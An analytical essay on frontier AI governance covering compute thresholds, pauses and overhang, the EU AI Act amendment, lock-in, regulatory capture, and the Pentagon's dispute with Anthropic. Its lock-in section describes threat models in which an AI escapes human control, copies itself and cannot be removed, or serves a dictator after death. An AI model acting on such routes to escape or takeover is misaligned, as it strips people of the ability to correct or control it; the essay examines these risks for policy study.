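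California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The governor vetoed it in September, the same month OpenAI released the first version of o1, which worked through problems at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini, a smaller version, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly not have been covered by the bill. Such models do better with more computing power per answer, which a training threshold doesn't count.

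The same threshold can also cover too many models. When the Biden administration first used 10²⁶ operations in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. The research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only 10²⁵ in about 27 months. A fixed threshold could therefore miss a dangerous model while covering hundreds of ordinary ones.

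Lawmakers could patch the definition. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests adding a lower limit, for example 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from longer thinking. But Ball and Ramakrishnan list many other questions a definition would have to settle, such as whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. Companies would have an incentive to choose whichever answers kept them below the limit.

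Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large companies instead of particular models. A law might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research, which would cover perhaps five to ten American firms. Ball told Wiblin that companies already track this spending carefully because it is tax-deductible, and that they tend to overstate it. A company that hid its research spending to avoid the law would lose part of its deduction.

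A spending threshold seems a better trigger for rules about a company's safety practices, staff and secrets, since these change more slowly than models do. But it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, which would become more likely as methods got cheaper. Somebody would also have to update the threshold.

Waiting doesn't always lead to a better definition. A year after the veto, California passed SB 53 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although its strictest duties apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York's original law also covered small models trained to imitate large ones. According to Maldonado, the state removed that provision in March 2026 to match California's wording. Lawmakers knew more about the technology by then, but they seem to have cared more about keeping the rules consistent across states.

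### Work that moves elsewhere

An early rule is more likely to bind only one country, because other governments will not yet see the danger. Developers elsewhere can continue, and researchers can move to join them. A frontier project needs huge data centres, which makes it harder to move than an app company, so the displaced work would probably start out smaller. How much that helps depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind the foreign developers are.

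Work can also move within a country. If a pause exempts national security, Bostrom expects some of it to shift into the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less openness and possibly less skilful safety research. An international ban that also covered the military would avoid this, but would tempt countries to cheat.

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. If the leading company stops on its own, the pause lasts only until a rival catches up, which Bostrom estimates would take a few months at most. A national moratorium can last longer and carries more of the risks in the table. A worldwide ban leaves development to the least cooperative countries if enforcement is weak. If enforcement is strong, development has nowhere to resume should the ban prove to be a mistake. Preventing development from moving elsewhere therefore tends to make a mistake harder to escape.

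### Progress that builds up during a pause

A pause on developing stronger models may not stop people from making better chips or discovering better methods. These unused improvements are called an *overhang*. If companies can use all of them as soon as the pause ends, AI may advance faster than it would have without a pause, and people will have had less practice with intermediate models.

Suppose companies' computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months. After a two-year pause, companies would have 16 times as much computing power and need only an eighth as much to train the same model, so they could train models with the equivalent of 128 times as much computing power as before. Progress would probably slow if companies couldn't sell stronger models. If both rates fell by half, the increase would be about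 elevenfold.

This is a strong argument against ending a pause all at once, but a weaker one against pausing. Gan's learn-then-replay plan avoids the jump because companies resume their original development path instead of using everything at once. A speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's would have a similar effect. Both require the regulator to keep some control after the pause ends, which a law that expires would not provide.

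### False alarms

People who obey a warning and see no danger may ignore the next one. Some loss of trust is reasonable. Someone who starts out thinking the annual risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10 percent or 1 percent should be only 38 percent confident in the higher figure after five years without a catastrophe. But the public may treat those five years as proof that the warning was foolish, even though a 10 percent annual risk leaves a 59 percent chance of getting through them safely.

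The one recent example, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, is only partly reassuring. No pause followed, and neither did a catastrophe. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that policy discussion had swung from too much attention to risk in 2023 and 2024 to too much enthusiasm from 2025. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that he partly blamed sensational voices who had demanded extreme action without evidence. But other things also changed in 2025, including the American government. After the break-ins of July 2026, the leading companies asked for rules, so any loss of trust was not permanent. An unnecessary pause that put people out of work might have done more lasting damage than a letter that was ignored.

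### Europe revises its AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on eight practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Rules for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, education and credit, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

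On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. High-risk systems sold on their own now have until 2 December 2027, sixteen months longer. Those built into products such as toys and lifts have until 2 August 2028, a year longer.

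The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains why lawmakers changed the Act. Their reasons point to several kinds of mistake:

| Change | Reason | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Later dates for high-risk rules | Technical standards and national authorities were not ready | A timetable set too early |
| Clearer definition of a "safety component" | Companies couldn't tell which systems it covered | Poor drafting |
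| Weaker duty to teach staff about AI | The original burdened small firms and didn't suit every company | Too strict |
| A ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Such systems had spread since the Act passed | A gap in the original law |

Technology overtook the Act twice, first when ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations and later when image generators spread. Both times, lawmakers responded by adding rules. The delay happened because the standards writers were late, not because the technology had changed. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer, thinks the August 2026 deadline would have been practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

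In TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, defended the postponement as a way to get the standards and guidelines ready, not a retreat. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo's underlying complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If that is right, the Act is too strict rather than too early, and delaying it another sixteen months won't fix the problem.

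According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models, were not delayed, and the amendment gave the Commission's AI Office stronger powers to investigate and penalise companies. So Europe's experience is good evidence that lawmakers misjudge how long preparation takes, but weak evidence that rules on frontier models came too soon.

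### The case for acting before everything is clear

Supporters of early rules reply that lawmakers can amend them. The strength of this reply depends on how likely lawmakers are to do so. Suppose a well-aimed rule does 10 units of good a year and a badly aimed one does 5 units of harm, and that lawmakers have a 60 percent chance of aiming well now and a 90 percent chance in two years. Over ten years, acting now and never revising the rule produces a net benefit of 40 units on average, waiting two years produces 68, and acting now and revising after two years produces 76.

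With these numbers, acting now is better only if lawmakers are more than about 78 percent likely to make the revision. But that threshold falls to about 40 percent if there is only an 80 percent chance that lawmakers who wait will pass anything in two years.

Europe took about eight months to amend its Act, from proposal to entry into force, and New York revised its law before it took effect. The Commission can also change its threshold of 10²⁵ operations without passing a new law. These signs are encouraging, but they all come from the first few years, when few officials or companies had built much around the original rules.

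Another reply is that agencies learn by doing the work. The Cato Institute, which usually favours small government, says existing institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models, but adds that complexity is no excuse for inaction. Two years after the Act entered into force, Europe's amendment directs the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. Waiting produces a better rule only if someone uses the time to learn, and a government that hires no one until the technology settles will still have an inexperienced agency at that point.

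Ball thinks democratic governments are meant to react to problems rather than anticipate them. Reacting works for harms that people survive, but clear evidence of a catastrophic danger might arrive very late. In Gan's scenario of racing at full speed, three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months. Even Europe's fairly quick amendment took more than six months.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Ball makes exceptions for well-defined threats, including some in biosecurity and cybersecurity. He also supports transparency duties and whistleblower protections, which he expects to help in almost any future. He opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, after reasoning models impressed him. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, may be to gather evidence about the risks. Rules that do this are much less likely to be premature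 than rules that rely on guesses.

### How to tell whether a rule came too early

To show that a rule was premature, critics would need to identify a fact that lawmakers got wrong, show when reliable information about it became available, and argue that a rule written then would have been better by enough to justify the wait. A decade without a disaster would not show this, and neither would an amendment, since it may have corrected poor drafting or closed a gap.

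Researchers could test fairly directly whether a threshold was set too early. They could count how many of the models that independent testers judge dangerous fall below it, and how many harmless ones fall above it. They could then run the same check on a spending threshold proposed two years later to see whether the extra time had led to a better rule. If the later threshold did no better, the earlier one wasn't premature, though it might still be a bad rule.

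Paperwork is harder to judge, because companies have reasons to exaggerate the burden. Staff time records would help, particularly if researchers compared teams covered by the law with similar teams that weren't, and asked outside experts which tasks had uncovered real dangers. To measure displacement, researchers could check whether training projects and senior staff left the country faster after the rule than before it, and faster than they left comparable countries without such a rule.

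California's first summary of incident reports, due in January 2027, will be an early test of SB 53. If the summary helps the legislature replace the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a better one, the law will have produced some of the knowledge its critics wanted to wait for.

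## Lock-in and rules that are never undone

A law that comes too early does limited harm if lawmakers soon correct it. Some critics fear that lawmakers will never correct an AI rule, and that the rule or an institution that grows out of it could keep the world in a bad state for centuries.

### How to measure permanence

Suppose a society has a probability *q* of leaving its current state in any given century. The chance that it is still in that state after *n* centuries is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and the state lasts 1/*q* centuries on average:

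| Chance of leaving per century (*q*) | Average length | Chance of lasting ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 centuries | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10 centuries | 35% |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 90% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 99.9% |

Ordinary bad laws don't last nearly long enough to count as lock-in on this scale. If a legislature has a 5 percent chance of repealing a law each year, the law lasts 20 years on average and has about a 0.6 percent chance of surviving a century.

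A mistake that people can reverse may still be terrible. At today's death rate, about 3 billion people would die during a 50-year halt to AI, and better medicine might have saved many of them. But people born after the halt could still have the future they would have had without it, whereas lock-in would rule that future out.

Nobody knows *q* for a new institution. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that a new AI authority has an ordinary *q* of 50 percent, but sees a 1 percent chance that its *q* is only 0.01 percent. The authority's expected lifespan is then about 102 centuries, 100 of which come from the 1 percent chance. So a person can believe that nearly all rules end and still worry about lock-in. But the 1 percent is a guess, and a slightly different guess would give a very different answer.

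People also disagree about what lock-in is. *What is lock in* quotes a broad definition that can cover any feature of the world, not just a whole society. The physicist Jess Riedel's narrower definition requires a single supreme decision-maker whose values never change and which is based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. A permanent ban on AGI could meet the broad definition but not Riedel's, because there would be no AGI to run the world.

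### Why advanced AI might lower the chance of leaving

Past regimes ended because rulers died, their successors wanted something else, soldiers and officials disobeyed, or a stronger rival arrived. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove most of these causes.

An institution could store its goals digitally, along with AI systems that understand them, so later generations would not have to guess what the founders meant. If it kept ten copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of corruption in a year, and repaired damaged copies annually, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 10²⁰. AI staff would not age, and the institution could compare them with earlier versions to detect any change in their goals. Copies in many places would survive a local disaster. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military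 power, no one could overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human thinking and institutions would not speed up nearly as much. If events moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and almost seven years' worth of change would have happened in the eight months Europe took to amend its AI Act. Governments would therefore have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions with little time to think about any of them.

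But *AGI and Lock-In* is mainly about what technology would permit, not what is likely to happen. The lock-in it describes would require one institution to hold most of the world's military and economic power, and its founders to want its goals fixed forever. They would also need AI that reliably keeps the goals they gave it, which nobody yet knows how to build. If several rival powers remained, each might have to keep changing to avoid falling behind. Faster progress could also raise *q*, because each century would contain more of the upheavals that have ended past regimes.

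Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he names lock-in as a weak point of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues supply much of the missing detail, but no one can test their conclusion. By the same arithmetic that applies to catastrophes, we would have to watch a society go unchanged for about 300 centuries to rule out a *q* above 1 percent.

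These mechanisms need advanced AI, so a strict ban would forbid the technology that could make the ban last for a million years. The ban would instead depend on officials, who change their minds and eventually die. They might still use whatever AI the ban allowed to watch for violations, which could make it last longer than older prohibitions did.

### Agencies that outlive their purpose

Government agencies acquire budgets, along with staff and supporters who have reasons to keep them open. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 American federal organisations that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. If agencies kept closing at that rate, 72 percent would survive a century, and between 3 and 4 percent would survive a thousand years.

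Another political scientist, David Lewis, later studied agencies that the American government created after 1946 and found that about 60 percent had closed by 1997. If they had been at risk of closure for an average of 25 years, only about 2 percent would survive a century at that rate. The two results differ partly because Kaufman began with agencies that had already survived until 1923, while Lewis included those that closed early. Neither result accounts for the fact that when an agency closes, another often takes over its powers.

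The Civil Aeronautics Board shows that a costly agency can entrench itself and still be abolished. From 1938 it decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it approved none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic services. But the board had no power over flights within a single state, and airlines that flew only within California or Texas charged much less. Critics could cite those fares as evidence of how much the rules were costing passengers elsewhere. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, and the board closed at the start of 1985.

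Voters could judge a national AI rule by what people in other countries had gained or suffered without it, but a worldwide rule would leave no such comparison.

### Who gains from keeping a costly rule

The airlines that already had routes benefited from the board's refusals. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year and brings five companies $100 million each. Few customers would write a letter to save $5, but each company could spend millions on lobbyists and still profit. The rule might survive for decades even though most voters would be better off without it.

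Critics of an AI pause expect something similar. Before introducing his bill, Senator Sanders wrote to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to call for a pause, which Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, called the wrong solution. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* argues that a pause would protect the current leaders from competitors, and compares it to the License Raj, India's system of industrial permits. Big businesses there hired lawyers and made friends in government, while rules meant to help small producers kept them from growing.

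The comparison is useful, but it is better evidence that regulation can do harm than that it can become permanent. India set up the system in the early 1950s, and it held the country back for about forty years. The government dismantled most of it in 1991, during a financial crisis.

The article also overstates how clearly a pause would help the leading AI companies. A pause would stop smaller rivals from overtaking them, but it would also keep the leaders from selling better models, and Amodei has called a pause undesirable. A licensing system would probably suit large companies better. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.5 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and half at one that earns $100 million. California's $500 million revenue threshold avoids much of this problem, though a company just below it might hesitate to grow. The Daily Wire itself accepts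 guardrails for the largest frontier models.

Company leaders' requests for rules have also made people suspicious. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) considers whether the leaders want a cartel with captured regulators, a break from an expensive race, or a way to prevent stricter rules. It calls these suspicions natural but still supports a slowdown, because banks, drug makers and nuclear plants can also do great damage and governments rightly regulate them. That seems right, since a company can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule. Its motives matter more when officials write the details, such as who may do the testing and which methods count as safe.

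In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) explains how those details could shape the technology itself. The first successful companies in a market tend to gain political influence first. If a newcomer threatens to overtake them with a different method, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers who expect this will copy the established method to be safe, and better methods may go unexplored.

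But Callander also sees delay as a danger, in a political version of Collingridge's dilemma. By the time a legislature has learned which rule it wants, companies may be powerful enough to block it, so waiting to avoid entrenching a bad rule may make it hard to pass any rule later. An industry's power depends on how many voters it employs and where they live, how much money it has, and how much the public likes it. Callander notes that the cryptocurrency industry used its wealth to become the largest political donor of the 2024 American elections.

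Callander suggests giving a new agency clear authority over AI before the industry becomes too strong. Otherwise companies can seek out whichever existing agency is friendliest to them. He would also consider separating the parts of the industry with the most money from those with the most jobs, so that no single group has both. He supports these ideas with reasoning rather than measurements, and he accepts that companies might capture the new agency too.

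### A pause that nobody ends

Captured agencies and industrial permits have usually ended within a century. A permanent ban on advanced AI would be more serious, because people might never get the technology's benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

A temporary delay could become permanent through repeated postponement. People often give far more weight to what happens now than to what happens later, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Suppose launching a superintelligence would cause 10 units of harm at once and bring 15 units of benefit later, and officials count anything in the future at half its value. Launching today looks like a loss of 2.5, because they count the harm in full but halve the benefit. Launching next year looks like a gain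 of 2.5, because they halve both. They schedule the launch for next year, but when next year comes, the same reasoning leads them to postpone it again.

The other way does not require anyone to be inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always have good personal reasons to wait. By the time the wait is over, others as young as they were will have replaced them.

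Bostrom's life expectancy model, with a 3 percent discount rate, shows how this could happen. Suppose safety research has stalled, so the choice is between launching now and never launching. Someone who expects to live 60 more years should accept a launch risk of up to about 34 percent. The limit is 44 percent for someone with 40 years left and 76 percent for someone with ten. If the risk is stuck at 40 percent, leaders with 60 years left would refuse to launch, although a person with the average 40 years left would accept. Each new group of young leaders would also refuse.

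But real leaders tend to be older. A senator in their sixties might expect to live about 20 more years, which would make the limit 62 percent. For such leaders to pause forever, they would have to be thinking of younger voters or future generations, in which case waiting might not be a mistake.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent superintelligence from being postponed forever, because someone else would go ahead. He worries more about endless postponement under a single dominant power, or under an international body with wide discretion over timing. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would come close to creating such a body. Bostrom also thinks a pause is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for technical reasons.

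Temporary halts sometimes become permanent. The German reactor closures of 2011 began as a three-month shutdown, and none of those reactors has restarted. In 1976, California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government had an approved way to dispose of nuclear waste permanently. The federal government still had none in 2025, so a condition that sounded reasonable had kept the ban in force for almost half a century.

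In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, the supporter of a pause answers this concern by proposing that the United States and China agree in advance on "green lines", the safety controls that would let development resume. People could keep using existing chatbots in the meantime. The supporter admits that such a plan could still turn into something more extreme.

Green lines help only if someone can reach them. California's condition depended on a decision the state did not control. By contrast, in 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed in 2017 once it had a process for reviewing them. Requiring proof that a new AI system is safe would be like California's condition, because nobody knows how to provide that proof. A requirement to pass specified tests would be easier to meet, though the tests might miss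 a danger.

### Whether a stopped technology starts again

Katja Grace, a researcher who favours stopping dangerous AI, thinks the worry about permanent bans is badly overstated. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to someone on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She argues that forever is a long time and that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She also objects that those who worry about this treat people today as much more capable of acting than their successors. But she finds the disagreement so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something.

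The blogger wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI development would be hard to restart after a pause. On this view, AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and they keep investing because AI is advancing quickly. A pause would break this cycle and frighten investors, leaving only the slow improvement of computer chips to drive progress.

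Even if that is right, the delay would probably be decades rather than centuries. Suppose spending on AI fell a hundredfold and never recovered, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years. After about 17 years, a project's reduced budget would buy as much computing power as its original budget did before the cut. Investors lost interest in AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and came back both times.

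The record of other technologies fits neither view perfectly:

| Technology | Start of the halt | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Japan, under heavy restrictions | 1600s | About 250 years | American warships arrived |
| New nuclear plants in California | 1976 | 49 years by 2025 | Still in force then |
| Civilian supersonic flight over American land | 1973 | 52 years | The president ordered regulators to lift the ban |
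| New reactors in Sweden | 1980 | 30 years | Parliament reversed its policy |
| American vaccines made from group A streptococcus | 1979 | About 26 years | The FDA withdrew its rule |
| All nuclear power in Japan | 2013 | Almost 2 years | Regulators approved the first restarts |

These examples aren't a random sample, so they can't give a reliable value for *q*, but they show that countries can leave valuable technologies unused for decades. Group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat and rheumatic fever, was killing roughly half a million people a year when the FDA withdrew its rule. Twenty years later there was still no licensed vaccine. Sweden also hasn't finished a new reactor since its parliament changed course in 2010. Permission to restart doesn't bring back lost skills and investment, which supports wolajacy's point.

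Nuclear power is an imperfect test of Grace's claim because countries that gave it up could burn coal and gas instead. These substitutes were deadly, but people still had electricity, so most voters did not notice what they had lost. If superintelligence could cure ageing, there would be no comparable substitute, and people would have a much stronger reason to restart AI development, though they might not believe in the cure before seeing it. Nuclear power is also only about seventy years old, so it provides no evidence about what would happen over centuries.

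Grace's earlier work makes her claim a little harder to defend. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that not building a dangerous machine is an obvious option and not hard to imagine in the real world. The more easily people can stop a valuable technology, the less confident anyone can be that they will soon restart it.

She is probably right that a halt would not last for many centuries, but "not for long" could easily mean fifty years. The pressure on a ban would grow as AI became cheaper to build. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, it will fall a thousandfold in less than seven years. Bostrom imagines a pause that holds until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, by which point no government could control it.

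A ban that also stopped research and chip production could avoid this. Outsiders ended Japan's restrictions on firearms, but there would be no outsiders to end the ban if every country enforced it.

### Lock-in without regulation

Leaving AI unregulated could also lock in a bad state, and would make the mechanisms that Finnveden and colleagues describe available sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a superintelligent AI, or whoever controls it, could take over.

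A company might come to set the rules for everyone else without capturing a regulator, if its AI improved itself so quickly that no rival could catch up. Today even the richest company depends on thousands of employees, who can resign, and on suppliers and customers, who can go elsewhere. Those people would lose most of their influence if AI systems did nearly all of the company's work.

A state that won the AI race could use AI to replace soldiers and officials who might disobey. This could happen with or without AI safety rules, though some rules would make it easier. A dictator's death has often given a country the chance to change course, but AI systems could keep following the dictator's instructions afterward.

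An AI system that escaped human control might be the hardest of all to remove, because it could copy itself, would not age and might have no human supporters who could change their minds. Permanent loss of human control already counts as a catastrophe, so anything that raises the hazard also raises the chance of this kind of lock-in.

People could still reverse a mistaken ban, at least in democracies, because they would still control their governments' policies. If an unregulated race led to rule by an AI, or by a person with an obedient AI workforce, they might have no way to change anything. Some rules could combine the two dangers, for example by letting a few licensed developers build AGI while keeping everyone else out.

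MacAskill and Moorhouse think some safeguards have to be in place before AI becomes that powerful. Rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner has little reason to agree afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. A leading company would gain little from either measure, so governments would probably have to require them by law.

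## Concentrated power and government misuse of AI rules

Most safeguards against a takeover by a company or an AI system would be laws, and a government could misuse some of them. Officials who can block a model because it might help someone build a weapon could also try to block one because it produces criticism of the president.

### From safety terms to political control

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made this argument at length in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026). It has four premises:

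1. AI safety law needs broad terms such as "catastrophic risk", because nobody can list every danger in advance.
2. Officials decide what those terms mean.
3. Some future government will want to punish AI companies or give them orders.
4. Whoever controls AI will control much else.

Patel imagines officials calling a model manipulative because it tells users that a tariff is a mistake. Officials could also label a model a threat to national security if it won't help with mass surveillance, or an "autonomy risk" (the danger that AI acts on its own against people's wishes) if it refuses any government order.

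Lawmakers can partly avoid the first premise. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and only if it involves one of a few listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Officials would struggle to fit an opinion about tariffs into that definition. The Sanders and Casar bill gives them much more discretion. But a short list can miss unforeseen dangers, so people who worry about those will keep asking for broader terms.

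The second premise is true at first but less true later, because courts can overrule officials. A company may have to obey officials for months before a court overrules them.

The third premise is hard to deny if the law lasts, because the people who pass it can't choose who will apply it in thirty years. Suppose each new government has only a 10 percent chance of wanting to use AI law against its critics. The chance that at least one will want to is 19 percent over the next two governments and 65 percent over the next ten.

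For the fourth premise, Patel relies on a forecast that AI will make up 99 percent of the workforce within twenty years, including soldiers and police. He also estimates the cost of having AI watch every security camera in America. He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, about 1,000 tokens (the small units of data that models process) per frame, and a price of ten cents per million tokens. That comes to about $315 per camera per year, or roughly $30 billion in total. Patel expects the price to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the bill down to about $3 million by 2030. Even if the price only halved each year, the bill would be about $2 billion, which the American government could easily afford.

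Officials could do all of this without any AI safety law. Patel himself points out that much mass surveillance is already legal in America, because the constitutional protection against searches doesn't cover data that people share with their banks and phone companies. Agencies have lacked the staff to go through it all. If the leading companies refused to help, he expects an agency could use a freely downloadable model about a year later. He therefore wants laws that limit what the government may do with AI, along with bans on particular destructive uses such as cyberattacks.

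Three years earlier, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had warned about a different concentration of power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a pen is, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee has to keep the full model from the public and allow access only through a restricted service. The few people with full access then have a large advantage over everyone else, and anyone who wants power will try to join, bribe or rob them. Howard thinks a licensing board that decides who can build such models might become the most powerful group in the world. He also thinks these effects might be impossible to undo.

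Howard would regulate how people use AI but not how they develop it, because he thinks a model can't do harm until someone uses it. The break-ins of July 2026 have weakened that argument, because they happened during testing, which a law on applications such as medicine or banking would not have covered. Patel's preferred bans have a similar gap. A law against launching cyberattacks works well against people who intend to launch one, but OpenAI's staff did not intend to.

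Other critics argue that governments have stronger incentives to pursue AI's benefits than to prevent a catastrophe. Voters notice benefits that arrive before the next election, and armies want weapons that their rivals lack, but most victims of a catastrophe would live in other countries or in the future. A government may therefore regulate companies strictly while racing to put AI into its own army and police. The nuclear powers did something similar when they regulated power stations tightly but built large stocks of bombs. This is a good reason to distrust military exemptions in AI laws, but a weaker reason to oppose such laws altogether, because a government can build AI weapons without them.

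### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Patel was responding to a dispute that had become public two weeks earlier. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in March 2025, and by September it insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

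In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with one of two measures, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. He would either use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry, on the grounds that the company was essential to national security, or declare it a "supply chain risk", meaning a supplier whose products endanger national security. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, though the Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months.

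The Pentagon argued that it must be able to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier should not choose its missions. Patel has some sympathy with this, and says he might have refused to buy Claude too, because a military can't let a contractor keep a kill switch on something it depends on. He objects that the government tried to damage Anthropic's business with everyone else. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, similarly objects that Hegseth could have just ended the contract. People had accused Wiblin of hypocrisy for opposing the Pentagon after years of calling for more government oversight of AI, but someone can want the government to regulate AI without wanting it to punish its critics.

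Anthropic had reasons to want more than a promise of lawful use. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, once collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a secret court order, and used an anti-terrorism law to justify it.

Hegseth based the designation on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. The two laws use similar words:

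| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Supply chain law of 2018 (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last threat on the list, after sabotage | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
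| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | A failed contract negotiation |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already suspended the measures challenged in her court in March. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that in August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. Her evidence included an internal Pentagon memo that raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if asked. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that invoking national security is "not a blank check" to punish critics.

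The appeals court in Washington disagreed. The majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating the product, whatever the company's motive. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. They also accepted the Pentagon's fear that the company might change Claude in a way that stopped it from performing military tasks.

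Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts listed before it. By the same logic, a lease that forbids tenants to smash, burn or otherwise alter the furniture probably doesn't forbid them to move a chair. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could cover any supplier that sends out software updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of whether it could also cover a logistics company that won't send unprotected staff into a war zone.

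In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) also complained about the procedure, noting that Hegseth's formal determination was dated 3 March but did not arrive until 19 March. The majority thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly. War with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation stays in force while the request is pending. Contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it.

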